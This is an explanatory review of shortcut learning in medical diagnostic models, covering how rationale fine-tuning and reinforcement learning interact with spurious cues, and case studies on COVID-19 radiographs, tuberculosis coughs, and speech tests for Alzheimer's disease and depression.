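# Shortcut learning in multimodal medical diagnostic models, and whether fine-tuning on rationales reduces it

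## What shortcut learning is and why rationales might reduce it

A diagnostic model takes data about a patient and returns a diagnosis or the probability of one. The data may be a chest radiograph, a recording of a cough, the transcript of an interview or the codes in a health record. Each kind of input is a modality, and a multimodal model takes more than one. Most such models are neural networks, which learn their decision rule from examples instead of following one that a person wrote. Developers train the network on data from many patients whom doctors have already diagnosed, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to bring its outputs closer to the doctors' diagnoses.

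That procedure does not require the rule to be medical. If most of the pneumonia patients came from one hospital, and that hospital's scanner leaves a trace on its images, then the trace predicts pneumonia. A shortcut is a cue like this, which predicts the diagnosis in the training data but is not evidence of the disease and may not predict it elsewhere. Shortcut learning occurs when a model comes to depend on such a cue. One proposed remedy is to train the model on rationales, which are written explanations that link the patient's data to the diagnosis. The hope is that a model that has to name clinical evidence will also use it.

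### Three kinds of cue

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, classify decision rules by the tests they pass. Some rules work only on the training data. Shortcuts also work on a random sample held back from the same dataset, but only the intended rule still works on data that differ systematically from the training data. In their example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons on pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to use position, and its performance fell to chance when the shapes moved. The common practice of testing on a random tenth or fifth of the patients therefore cannot expose a shortcut, because the shortcut also works on those patients' data. An external test can expose it because the test data come from a hospital, population,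 language or recording procedure that was absent from training.

The most obvious medical shortcuts are signs of where the data was recorded. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia model that did well on radiographs from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on those from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's rate of pneumonia to make its predictions.

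Wording can also provide shortcuts. The language model BERT scored above chance on a test of argument comprehension by detecting the word "not", without understanding the arguments. A medical model that receives a question with an image, or a transcript with a voice recording, could rely on similar cues in the text.

Real clinical signs can also mislead a model when their meaning changes between settings. A chronic cough is some evidence of tuberculosis in a general clinic, but much weaker evidence in a clinic for smokers' lung disease, where nearly everyone coughs. The cough is not strictly a shortcut, because it does bear on the disease. But a model that gives it the same weight in both clinics will lose accuracy in the second, just as it would if it had relied on a metal token. The loss of accuracy alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the model used a shortcut or a real sign whose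 meaning changed.

### A worked example

Suppose a training set has 1,000 patients, 500 with a disease and 500 without. A hospital marker on the image matches the diagnosis in 90% of cases, meaning that it is present when the patient has the disease and absent when the patient doesn't. A clinical sign matches the diagnosis in 80% of cases. If their mismatches are independent, both match in 720 cases, only the marker in 180, only the sign in 80, and neither in 20.

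A model that uses only the marker diagnoses 900 patients correctly, and one that uses only the sign diagnoses 800 correctly. A model that uses both cannot do better than 900. The cues conflict in 260 cases and the marker is right in 180 of them, so the best policy is to follow the marker in every conflict, which gives the same diagnoses as using the marker alone. The sign affects only the model's confidence, which is 97% when the cues agree and 69% when they conflict.

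Training also favors the marker. The usual objective, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A model with no information has a loss of 0.69 per patient. Using the sign alone lowers the loss to 0.50, and using the marker alone lowers it to 0.33, so the marker offers the larger reduction from the start. Once the model has learned the marker, the sign can lower the loss by only another 0.07. In real networks, the marker has the further advantage that a metal token is easier to detect than a faint shadow on a lung. Geirhos and colleagues also note that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

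If the model is then used at a hospital where the marker appears at random among patients, its diagnoses still follow the marker. Half of them are therefore wrong, even though the sign predicts disease as well as before. The model gives a patient with the marker but without the sign a 69% probability of disease, when the true probability is 20%.

How bad this looks depends on the metric. F1 reflects both how many cases a model catches and how many false alarms it raises. It equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. F1 requires a threshold above which the model declares disease, whereas AUC depends only on how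 the model ranks patients.

| Model and setting | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker and sign, training data | 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Marker and sign, new hospital with the marker at random | 50% | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Marker and sign, new hospital with the marker on every image | 50% | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Sign alone, any of these settings | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If a hospital stamps the marker on every image, the model classifies every patient as sick. Its AUC still equals that of a model that never used the marker, because the marker raises all scores by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. An external test at a single hospital can therefore fail to reveal a shortcut if the results include only AUC.

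*Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) reports on models trained on 13 datasets of radiographs, CT scans, ECGs, lung sounds and discharge summaries. Their mean AUC was 0.87 on patients from the same source as the training data and 0.68 on external patients. A model trained on MIMIC-CXR radiographs, for example, had an AUC of 0.85 on that dataset and 0.73 on Stanford's CheXpert. The team then trained new models on data no clinician could read, with the pixels of each image or the letters and words of each text in random order. These models still reached a mean AUC of 0.73 on scrambled data from the training source, but only about 0.52, close to chance, on scrambled external data. This suggests that the training data contained cues other than anatomy that predicted the diagnosis only at that source.

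The scrambling test has two weaknesses. First, it shows which cues were available to learn, but a model trained on intact data may have used others. Second, its estimate of bias can include real signs of disease. On ECGs, the scrambled model had an AUC of 0.88. The team's formula takes the ordinary model's AUC and subtracts the scrambled model's margin above chance, which gives a predicted external AUC of 0.52. The actual external AUC was 0.70. The prediction may have been so low because scrambling an ECG preserves its range of voltages, and voltage is a sign of an enlarged heart.

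### How models train on rationales

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further so that it reproduces given target outputs. A language model produces its output token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one, and the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the input and on the tokens before it. The loss is the negative logarithm of that product. Write x for the patient's data, r for the rationale and y for the diagnosis. Label-only fine-tuning, where the target is the diagnosis by itself, has the loss −log p(y|x). Rationale-first fine-tuning puts the explanation before the diagnosis, and its loss splits in two:

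−log p(r|x) − log p(y|x,r)

The left term is the rationale and the right term is the diagnosis. Label-first fine-tuning reverses the order, so the model generates the diagnosis before the explanation. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025), a survey of these methods, calls the rationale-first order pre-thinking and the label-first order post-thinking, and describes pre-thinking as the most widely adopted.

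Clinicians' time is expensive, so the rationales usually come from a stronger "teacher" model, a practice known as rationale distillation. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) took rationales from PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, and trained much smaller models on two tasks at once, predicting the label and generating the rationale. On one benchmark of sentence pairs, a small model trained this way on an eighth of the data outperformed label-only fine-tuning on the full dataset. This is good evidence that training on rationales can reduce the amount of data needed, but it doesn't show whether rationales reduce shortcut learning, because benchmark accuracy doesn't reveal what the model relied on. In medical applications, the teacher model has also often been given the correct diagnosis before it writes the rationale.

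Reinforcement learning can train a model to reason without using written rationales as targets. Medical work repeatedly uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. The model samples several outputs for the same input, and a reward function scores each one. Training uses each output's relative score, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

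Suppose the model writes four answers about one radiograph of a patient with pneumonia, and three are correct. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer a score of +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. The optimiser then makes every token of the correct answers more probable and every token of the wrong one less probable, while a cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from the starting model keep the changes small. If all four answers had been correct, all four scores would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the image.

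The relative score applies to the whole output. A correct diagnosis based on the hospital marker gets the same +0.58 as one based on the lungs, and the explanation before it gets that score too, whether or not it is sound. DeepSeekMath also describes a variant that scores each reasoning step, but this requires a judge that can tell good steps from bad ones.

### What the rationale-first loss does to a shortcut

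Rationales might reduce shortcut learning because of the rationale term. To write "shadow in the lower left lung" for the right patients, a model has to detect shadows, which training on labels alone may not require. In the worked example, the clinical sign was worth only 0.07 under label-only fine-tuning once the model had the marker. If every rationale states truthfully whether the sign is present, detecting the sign is worth 0.57, because the marker predicts the sign poorly. If the diagnosis then depended only on the rationale, the marker could not affect the answer. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) states this formally as the condition that, given the reasoning, the answer must be independent of the prompt and of the spurious information in it.

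The loss does not enforce that condition. The diagnosis term is p(y|x,r), not p(y|r), so the model can still use the image, including the marker, when it makes the diagnosis. The sign, which the rationale now states, matches the diagnosis in 80% of cases, while the marker matches in 90%, so relying on the marker still gives the lowest loss. Such a model would describe the lungs correctly but base its diagnosis on the hospital.

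Rationales that a teacher writes to fit the known diagnosis cause a different problem. If the teacher reports the sign in every sick patient and denies it in every healthy one, the text reveals the diagnosis. The diagnosis term then falls almost to zero, and the model learns about the patient through the rationale term. But the marker predicts this text in 90% of cases, while the real sign predicts it in only 80%. The model therefore bases its rationale on the marker, and at a new hospital it will report a shadow wherever it finds the marker.

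In both cases, the two terms add up to −log p(r,y|x), and a model with unlimited data and capacity minimises that sum by reproducing the joint distribution of rationales and diagnoses in the training data. Averaged over the rationales it might write, its diagnoses then have the same probabilities as after label-only fine-tuning, including any reliance on the marker. Any benefit must therefore come from the limits of real training, such as too few patients, too small a network or an optimiser that stops early. Such limits are always present, so rationales may still help, but their effect will depend on what those limits are.

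Rationales are long, and ordinary fine-tuning gives every token equal weight, so the label can have little weight in training. *Supervised Fine-tuning with Synthetic Rationale Data Hurts Real-World Disease Prediction* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that with a rationale of 50 to 150 tokens, the label makes up less than 2% of the target. *Balanced Thinking* (Perek, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) discusses a visual reasoning dataset in which the average reasoning is 150 times as long as the average answer. Perek and colleagues weighted the reasoning and the answer separately, regardless of length, and shifted the emphasis towards the answer during training. This improved accuracy only slightly, by between 0.2 and 2.4 percentage points, for all three of their models on two sets of science and diagram questions.

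Token counts are only a rough guide to what a model learns. Most words in a rationale are easy to predict and add little to the loss, while a hard-to-predict label adds a lot. If an earlier rationale already reveals the answer, however, the label accounts for almost none of the loss.

### An early test on language tasks

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested this question directly, though outside medicine and with models that are tiny by present standards (140 to 774 million parameters). One task was to judge whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the other was to answer multiple-choice commonsense questions. They trained six models on each task, both on labels alone and on labels followed by human-written rationales. They varied the number of training examples from 1,000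 to 100,000 for the sentence pairs and up to 7,598 for the questions, and repeated each run with several random seeds, which produced over 700 trained models in total.

The study stands out because it measured shortcuts. The team searched the training data for features that occurred with particular labels more often than expected by chance. For example, "nobody" and "sleeping" were associated with contradiction, while high word overlap was associated with one sentence following from the other. They then divided the test items into an easy set, where these features point to the right answer, and a hard set, where they point to a wrong one. A model that relies on the features does much better on the easy set, so the gap between its scores measures how much it relies on them. For the sentence pairs, the team also used two challenge sets that other researchers had built to detect such shortcuts.

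With 1,000 sentence pairs, rationales helped some models. The clearest case was BART-large, which gained 2.0 points on the hard set from a baseline of 73.8. Its 14.7-point gap between the easy and hard sets also narrowed by 2.0 points, though with a standard error of 1.9. Rationales shuffled among the examples lowered the hard-set score by 2.5 points, so the content mattered and not just the extra text. With more data, the benefit tended to vanish or turn into harm, and most models did worse on the hard sets than the same models trained only on labels. The T5 family did worse on one challenge set at every amount of data. On the common-sense questions, most gains were no larger than the noise. Larger models within a family generally benefited more.

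Rationales helped with little data and hurt with more, which is roughly what one would expect if they affect the model only because training is limited. But this is weak support for that explanation, because these models wrote the label first, so the rationale could not have influenced the answer at test time. The study does not settle what happens when the reasoning precedes the diagnosis. It is safer to generalize the finding that changes in ordinary test accuracy were only loosely correlated with changes in the shortcut measures, with coefficients as low as 0.5 in absolute value. A rise in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped using a shortcut.

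### What a decisive experiment needs

To establish whether rationales reduce shortcut learning in a diagnostic model, an experiment needs a label-only arm, in which the same base model is fine-tuned in the same way on the same patients, with the diagnosis alone as the target. Researchers often compare their rationale-trained model with the model before any fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on labels alone may bring the same improvement or a larger one.

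It also needs an external test, because the marker is still 90% accurate on held-back patients from the training hospitals. A model that switched from the marker to the sign would look worse on those patients, with its accuracy dropping from 90% to 80%.

A rationale-trained model may score better on external data because it has dropped the shortcut, because it has only become better at reading the sign, or because the new hospital shares the old one's marker. To tell these explanations apart, one can change the shortcut cue without changing anything about the patient, for example by erasing the marker, moving it to another patient's image or rewording the question. In the worked example, reversing the marker reverses every diagnosis from the model that depends on it and none from the model that reads only the sign.

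Researchers can also intervene earlier, in the training data. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) built language tasks in which a spurious cue affected either 10% or 90% of the examples. They compared supervised fine-tuning with two methods that learn from both desirable and undesirable answers. The models often, but not always, performed worse when the cue affected 90% of examples, and no method was consistently best. Such control is harder to achieve with patient data, because experimenters must identify a shortcut before they can alter it.

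## Chest radiographs and coughs: the source of the recording predicts the diagnosis

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers identified a shortcut in real patient data and altered it. Developers of models for detecting the disease on chest radiographs often took all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset, trained networks on it following the approach of six recent papers, and investigated what the networks had learned.

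### One collection for the sick, another for the healthy

The positive images were 408 radiographs of 262 patients from GitHub-COVID, a repository of figures from scientific articles and other images from the web. The negative images were 112,120 radiographs from a single American hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Any consistent difference between the collections, such as the style of lettering on the image, therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. In the worked example, the clinical sign could still lower the training loss a little because the marker was only 90% accurate, but the sign adds no information when the marker is always right.

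Unsupervised domain adaptation, a common remedy, also fails on such data. It trains a network to form internal features that do not indicate where an image came from. If source and diagnosis coincide, those features cannot indicate the diagnosis either.

The main network was DenseNet-121, a standard choice in radiograph research. It did well on held-out images from the same two collections but lost half of its predictive performance on radiographs from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Valencian data also did well on images from their own dataset and poorly on the other one. The Valencian dataset had seemed cleaner because its 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images came from one region and one research team. But the negative images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, in a different period, so an image's source still predicted its diagnosis.

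Such a fall in AUC could also occur without any shortcut, if the cases at the new hospital are milder. Suppose that a clinical sign is present in 90% of severe cases, 60% of mild cases and 20% of healthy patients. A model that uses only this sign has an AUC of 0.85 if every case is severe and 0.70 if every case is mild. If the new hospital just has more sick patients of the same kind, AUC stays the same, although accuracy and F1 can change.

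Differences in disease severity could have explained the gap for the radiographs. Journals are more likely to print images with visible disease, whereas the Valencian labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Valencian images, counting a patient as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap persisted. It also persisted with simpler networks, so DenseNet's size is unlikely to be the cause. Relabelling removes the most obvious difference in severity but doesn't equalise it completely, since a radiologist may note anything from a faint shadow to extensive disease.

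*Deep learning-based COVID-19 pneumonia classification using chest CT images* (2021) reports even larger falls for models trained and tested on CT scans from the United States, China, Iran and Russia. Their AUC dropped close to 0.5 on any dataset they had not seen in training. Milder disease is unlikely to explain a drop to near chance, but we can't tell from the drop which cue the models used.

### What the radiograph networks responded to

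DeGrave and colleagues looked for the cue in three ways. They began with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a network's output. Their method gradually blends a radiograph with reference images and adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the letters marking the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on published figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely use these other regions to look for COVID-19.

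Next, the team trained a pair of generative networks to make negative radiographs look positive and vice versa. The training pushed the generators to produce images that a second network couldn't distinguish from real ones, and to restore the original when an image was converted there and back. The generators changed the opacity of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed side letters and altered the borders. The diagnostic networks reliably reversed their diagnoses on the converted images, so the conversions had changed most of what the networks relied on. But the lungs, letters and borders had changed together, so the reversals don't show which of them the networks had used.

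In the last test, the researchers exchanged the side letters between a positive and a negative radiograph and left the rest of each image alone. In the pair for which they give figures, the negative image's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million, and the positive image's log odds fell by 5.63, dividing the odds by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four of these swaps had a larger effect. In another edit, they moved a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where shoulders tended to appear in the positive collection. This multiplied the odds of COVID-19 by about 700.

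These edits are much better evidence than the saliency maps because they change the cue without changing the patient. The same edits could test a model trained on chest X-ray rationales. But edits to a few images can't show how many of the network's correct diagnoses depend on letters or shoulders. Other cues are harder to remove. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) found that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray equipment and its settings, can also act as shortcuts for COVID-19.

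### Shortcuts that an external test misses

The networks kept half of their performance on the Valencian radiographs, but DeGrave and colleagues argue against crediting that half to real signs of disease. The difference in how positive and negative patients were positioned existed in both datasets, so a network that had learned it from one could use it in the other. The researchers also trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-ray beam had passed through the chest, and both skills carried over to new hospitals. If more men than women test positive at both sites, for example, a network can gain accuracy from sex alone and keep that gain in the external test.

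The team concluded that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19, which goes a little further than the evidence. Half the performance was lost in the external test, and some of the remainder could also come from shortcuts because of the shared cues, but the study doesn't measure how much.

Testing at a second external site does not necessarily reveal a shortcut unless that site differs from the training data in the cue the model relies on. Adding a site to the training data may not improve performance elsewhere, either. Ong Ly and colleagues trained a network on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert radiographs together and tested it on NIH radiographs. Its AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.76 for a network trained on either collection alone. They suggest that the network may first recognise which hospital an image came from and then apply that hospital's shortcuts, although they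 did not test this.

### Estimating the loss without a second hospital

Many developers have no external data at all. Ong Ly and colleagues designed their scrambling test for this situation. After measuring the ordinary model's AUC on held-back patients, the developer resets the model and trains it again on scrambled data, with a fresh random order in every pass through the dataset. In an image, only the number of pixels at each level of brightness survives. The scrambled model's AUC on held-back patients then goes into the formula:

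estimated external AUC = ordinary AUC − (scrambled AUC − 0.5)

On COVID-19 radiographs from a public collection, the model's ordinary AUC was 0.99 and its scrambled AUC was 0.80. The formula gives about 0.69, and the model's actual AUC on radiographs from Toronto hospitals was 0.64. The table shows this case and four others, with small differences due to rounding.

| Training data | Ordinary AUC | Scrambled AUC | Estimated external AUC | Actual external AUC |
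|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 radiographs | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans for interstitial lung disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Discharge summaries, predicting readmission | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| CheXpert radiographs, tested on MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

Across the 11 pairs of training and external data, the estimate had a mean absolute error of 0.05 against the actual AUC, compared with 0.17 for the ordinary AUC. The estimate was closer in eight pairs. In the other three, all radiograph datasets, the AUC fell by only 0.02 to 0.05 and the formula predicted a larger fall. Some of the close matches are weak evidence because the external sets were small. For example, the 95% confidence interval of the actual AUC for lung sounds runs from 0.38 to 0.81.

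The subtraction has no firm theoretical basis. In the worked example from the previous section, the model with both cues had an AUC of 0.95. If scrambling preserved the marker and destroyed the sign, the scrambled model would have an AUC of 0.90, and the formula would predict 0.55. The true figure was 0.65 at the hospital where the marker appeared at random and 0.80 at the one that stamped it on every image. The formula subtracts too much because the two cues overlap. For most patients they indicate the same diagnosis, so losing one lowers the model's AUC by less than that cue's own AUC suggests. The formula also gives the same number for every hospital, although the loss depends on how the new hospital uses the marker.

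Scrambling also misses cues that depend on position. Moving a patient's shoulders up the image barely changes the count of light and dark pixels, so the test would probably overlook a cue that DeGrave's networks responded to strongly. The developer could scramble or mask the data differently, for example by covering the lungs in a pneumonia dataset, but would again have to guess where the shortcut is.

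### Coughs and the people who supplied them

The way an audio study recruits people can create a shortcut. For *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) collected recordings from 67,842 people in the United Kingdom, of whom 23,514 had tested positive. Many volunteers came from the national testing programme, where most people took a test because they had symptoms. The correlation between having symptoms and having COVID-19 was 0.66 in this sample. The team estimated that it would be 0.15 in a random sample of the public with 2% infected. A model that could detect symptoms from audio would therefore perform far better in the study than in ordinary screening.

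On a random split of the volunteers, the best model had an AUC of 0.846. The team then built a test set with equal numbers of infected and uninfected people for each combination of age, gender and reported symptoms, and the AUC dropped to 0.619. Roughly like swapping the letters in an image, this matching breaks the link between a suspected cue and the diagnosis. It also breaks real links, such as the one between COVID-19 and coughing, so part of the drop came from losing legitimate evidence that recruitment had exaggerated. For screening, the more damaging result may be that a questionnaire worked at least as well as audio. In a simulated general population, symptoms and demographic data gave an AUC of 0.757, and audio gave 0.733.

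Tuberculosis (TB) is a more promising target, because cough is a main symptom and the usual tests need sputum and a laboratory. The largest public effort, the CODA challenge, produced 11 models from the coughs of 2,143 adults in seven countries. *External validation of cough-based algorithms for pulmonary tuberculosis screening* (2026) reports results for these models on 303 adults with a cough in Lima. Their AUCs fell from 0.689–0.743 in the challenge to 0.480–0.615 in Peru, though the comparison does not show why.

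Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize*, using CODA recordings from Vietnam, Madagascar and Tanzania, the TBscreen dataset from Nairobi, and a dataset from two clinics in Zambia. They trained conventional classifiers on acoustic measurements and neural networks on spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time. In each split, they put all of a person's coughs in either the training data or the test data. For comparison, they trained a simple regression model on nine clinical variables, including age, HIV status, fever and weight loss.

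The conventional classifiers had AUCs of 0.63 to 0.71 within their own datasets, and the neural networks 0.64 to 0.76. Networks trained on CODA or on spontaneous TBscreen coughs scored below 0.6 elsewhere. Those trained in Zambia did better, but unevenly:

| Test data for models trained in Zambia | AUC from coughs | AUC from clinical variables |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back Zambian patients | 0.76 | 0.75 |
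| TBscreen, coughs on request | 0.74 | 0.65 (all TBscreen patients) |
| TBscreen, spontaneous coughs | 0.63 | 0.65 (all TBscreen patients) |
| CODA | 0.58 | 0.66 |

### Country, device or patient?

In CODA, each country had its own phone model and its own rate of TB: 40% of participants in the Vietnamese data, 48% in the Malagasy and 16% in the Tanzanian. Predicting TB from the country alone would give an AUC of about 0.63 on these 405 people, and the CODA-trained models scored 0.63 and 0.64 within the dataset. An AUC of this size is therefore possible without any information about the individual patient. The match doesn't show that the models used the country, because the team had balanced TB cases within each country and device during training to discourage this.

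The team rebuilt the challenge's best pipeline, which balances TB and non-TB cases across the whole dataset but not within each country, and plotted its average score in each country against that country's TB rate. The slope was 1.30 among people with TB and 1.20 among people without it. In the group without TB, the TB rate accounted for 95% of the variation between countries. A model that ignored the cough and output the country's TB rate would have a slope of 1 in both groups, and balancing the cases can raise it slightly.

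Differences in TB severity can't easily explain this result in people without TB. Their other lung diseases may vary between countries, but there is no obvious reason for these to follow the TB rate so closely. The main weakness is that the regressions cover at most seven countries. Both slopes fell to 0.33 when the team used a different network, narrowed the frequency range, trimmed each cough more tightly and balanced the data within countries. The team made these changes all at once, so we can't tell which of them helped.

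The Zambian clinics often recorded the same coughs on several devices at once, drawn from three phones and an audio recorder, which made it easier to isolate the effect of the device. Networks trained on one device generally did worse on the others. On recordings from the audio recorder, networks trained on a single phone had AUCs of 0.675, 0.655 and 0.725, while training on all three phones gave 0.732. Training on all three still did better when the team equalised the number of recordings, but only very slightly better than training on the best single phone.

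The Zambian experiment is evidence of device mismatch, not of shortcuts, although Zhang and colleagues treat the two as parts of the same problem. Within each clinic, the TB rate was almost the same for every device, so the networks could not use the device as a shortcut to the diagnosis. They lost accuracy because a different microphone changed the sound. In CODA, the phone did predict the diagnosis, because each country had its own phone.

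The team relies mainly on the clinical model to argue that differences between patients are not the whole explanation. Patients differed between datasets for this model too, yet its external AUCs stayed between 0.65 and 0.71. The comparison is suggestive, but the clinical model's CODA test included 1,037 people, over twice as many as the cough model's. The clinical model's rules also varied somewhat with the training data. Smoking raised the predicted risk of TB in the model trained in Zambia and lowered it in the other two, much as some speech markers of illness reverse between datasets.

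No experiment in the study isolated the effect of recruitment. The three projects differed in both whom they enrolled and how they confirmed TB, and the device test held recruitment largely constant. Matching people with and without TB on their symptoms, as Coppock and colleagues did for COVID-19, could show how much of a cough model's performance depends on who entered the study.

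## Speech tests for Alzheimer's disease and depression: cues from the recording and the interview

Speech tests for dementia and depression usually involve an interviewer as well as a patient. In the most common dementia test, the patient describes a drawing called Cookie Theft, and the interviewer may prompt or help. A model trained on these recordings can use the background noise and the interviewer's words as well as the patient's speech. In 2024, two teams showed that models can predict the diagnosis from either the noise or the interviewer's words, without any speech from the patient.

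### Silence that reveals the diagnosis

The Pitt corpus is the most widely used English dataset for detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, a network pretrained on unlabelled speech, on Pitt recordings of 168 people with probable or possible Alzheimer's and 99 healthy people. It reached 97.2% accuracy. The same method reached only about 80% on Mandarin recordings of the same task and on ADReSS and ADReSSo, two subsets of Pitt that the organisers of research competitions had cleaned of noise.

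To find out why, the team cut all speech out of each recording, joined the silent stretches together and trained the network on those.

| Recordings | Accuracy, full recording | Accuracy, silence only |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, after noise reduction and volume normalisation | 82.0% | 63.1% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | 61.3% |
| Mandarin | 81.0% | 57.3% |

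The network must have relied mainly on the noise or the volume in the silent stretches, because noise reduction lowered its accuracy on silence alone from 98.9% to 63.1%. Long pauses are a real sign of Alzheimer's, but noise reduction does not change how often or how long a person pauses, and joining the silent stretches hid most of the information about individual pauses.

In another experiment, the team trained the network on the patients' speech and tested it on the interviewer's speech from the same kind of session. The network predicted the patient's diagnosis with 83.1% accuracy on Pitt and 64.1% on the Mandarin data. Interviewers may speak differently to patients with dementia, which could explain accuracy somewhat above chance. The much higher accuracy on Pitt is consistent with background noise that is present whoever is speaking. The study does not establish why the noise differed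 between patients and healthy people.

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, repeated the silence test on five other speech datasets and found that silence often predicted the label as well as the full recording. Their results are less conclusive than those for Pitt. On 275 depression interviews, silence gave a weighted F1 (the average of the F1 for each class, weighted by class size) of 0.66 to 0.74, depending on the audio features, and full recordings gave 0.66 to 0.75. But 76% of these people were not depressed, so a model that labelled everyone as not depressed would score about 0.66. Silence and full recordings may have scored similarly mainly because neither predicted depression well. Bhalla, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *SpeechDx*, likewise found little evidence of depression in the audio of these interviews. The 12 pretrained audio networks they tested had AUCs from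 0.40 to 0.65, and even the best network's 95% confidence interval included chance.

The silence in Jouaiti and Ma's test may also have contained speech. Their detector labelled a sound as speech only at very high confidence, so it could have missed quiet or slurred speech, which is common in Parkinson's disease. This might explain why silence scored 0.65 to 0.71 on a Spanish Parkinson's dataset in which everyone was recorded with the same equipment and in the same conditions. The clearest result came from recordings of people who stutter, some made in a clinic and others at a university, where silence alone identified the place with an F1 of up to 0.89. Recording patients in one room and healthy people in another therefore gives a model a shortcut.

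### The interviewer's questions

Models that use transcripts instead of audio get no background sound, but their input may include the interviewer's words. DAIC-WOZ, the standard dataset for detecting depression from interviews, has 189 interviews with an animated character called Ellie. A hidden operator controlled Ellie and chose her lines from 191 prompts. The depression labels come from participants' scores on the PHQ-8 questionnaire, not from a clinician's diagnosis.

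Several teams had reported higher scores when they gave models both sides of the transcript, and credited the context that the questions provide. In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) tested another explanation by training two versions of each of two models, one on the participant's words alone and one on Ellie's words alone. The models were a graph network, which learns how strongly each word indicates depression, and Longformer, a language model for long documents.

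| Model | Macro F1, participant only | Macro F1, interviewer only |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Longformer | 0.72 | 0.84 |

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 for depressed people and the F1 for the others. The evaluation set had only 35 interviews, so small differences mean little. The graph network's scores correspond to five errors with the participant's words and four with Ellie's. Longformer's scores correspond to nine errors with the participant's words and five with Ellie's.

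The cue was in the later part of the interview. Longformer scored 0.60 on the first half of Ellie's prompts and 0.84 on both the second half and the full set. The words that the graph network associated with depression were concentrated where Ellie asks about past mental health problems. For example, if a participant says that they are in therapy, Ellie may ask whether they find it useful, so a model given only Ellie's prompts can infer the participant's answer from the next question.

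Being in therapy is real evidence of depression, so this cue is more closely related to the disease than background noise is. But the follow-up question is evidence only because the operator asks it after a particular answer. The cue counts as a shortcut because the model would overdiagnose depression if an interviewer asked everyone that question. The cue would also be of little use in screening, since it mainly identifies people who have already told the interviewer about their history.

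Burdisso and colleagues then deliberately exploited the cue. They classified a participant as depressed only if both versions of the graph network did. This rule reached a macro F1 of 0.90, the highest text-only score on the dataset at the time.

*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, extends the comparison to two more datasets. It reports the largest effect on ANDROIDS, a set of interviews with 116 Italians whose diagnoses came from clinicians. Longformer scored 0.98 on the interviewer's words and 0.79 on the participant's, even though the interviewers were told to say as little as possible. The graph network scored 0.97 and 0.93, and the interviewer's words it associated with depression came mainly from questions about family, work and the past week.

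On DAIC-WOZ, however, the advantage mostly disappeared when the team used the separate test interviews. The graph network scored 0.62 on Ellie's words and 0.59 on the participant's, while Longformer scored 0.53 and 0.68. The team had picked the settings that did best on the 35 evaluation interviews, which probably inflated the earlier scores. On E-DAIC, an extension of DAIC-WOZ, Longformer's test score was higher with the interviewer's words, at 0.56 against 0.40. The interviewer's questions can therefore predict depression, but how well varies by dataset and model.

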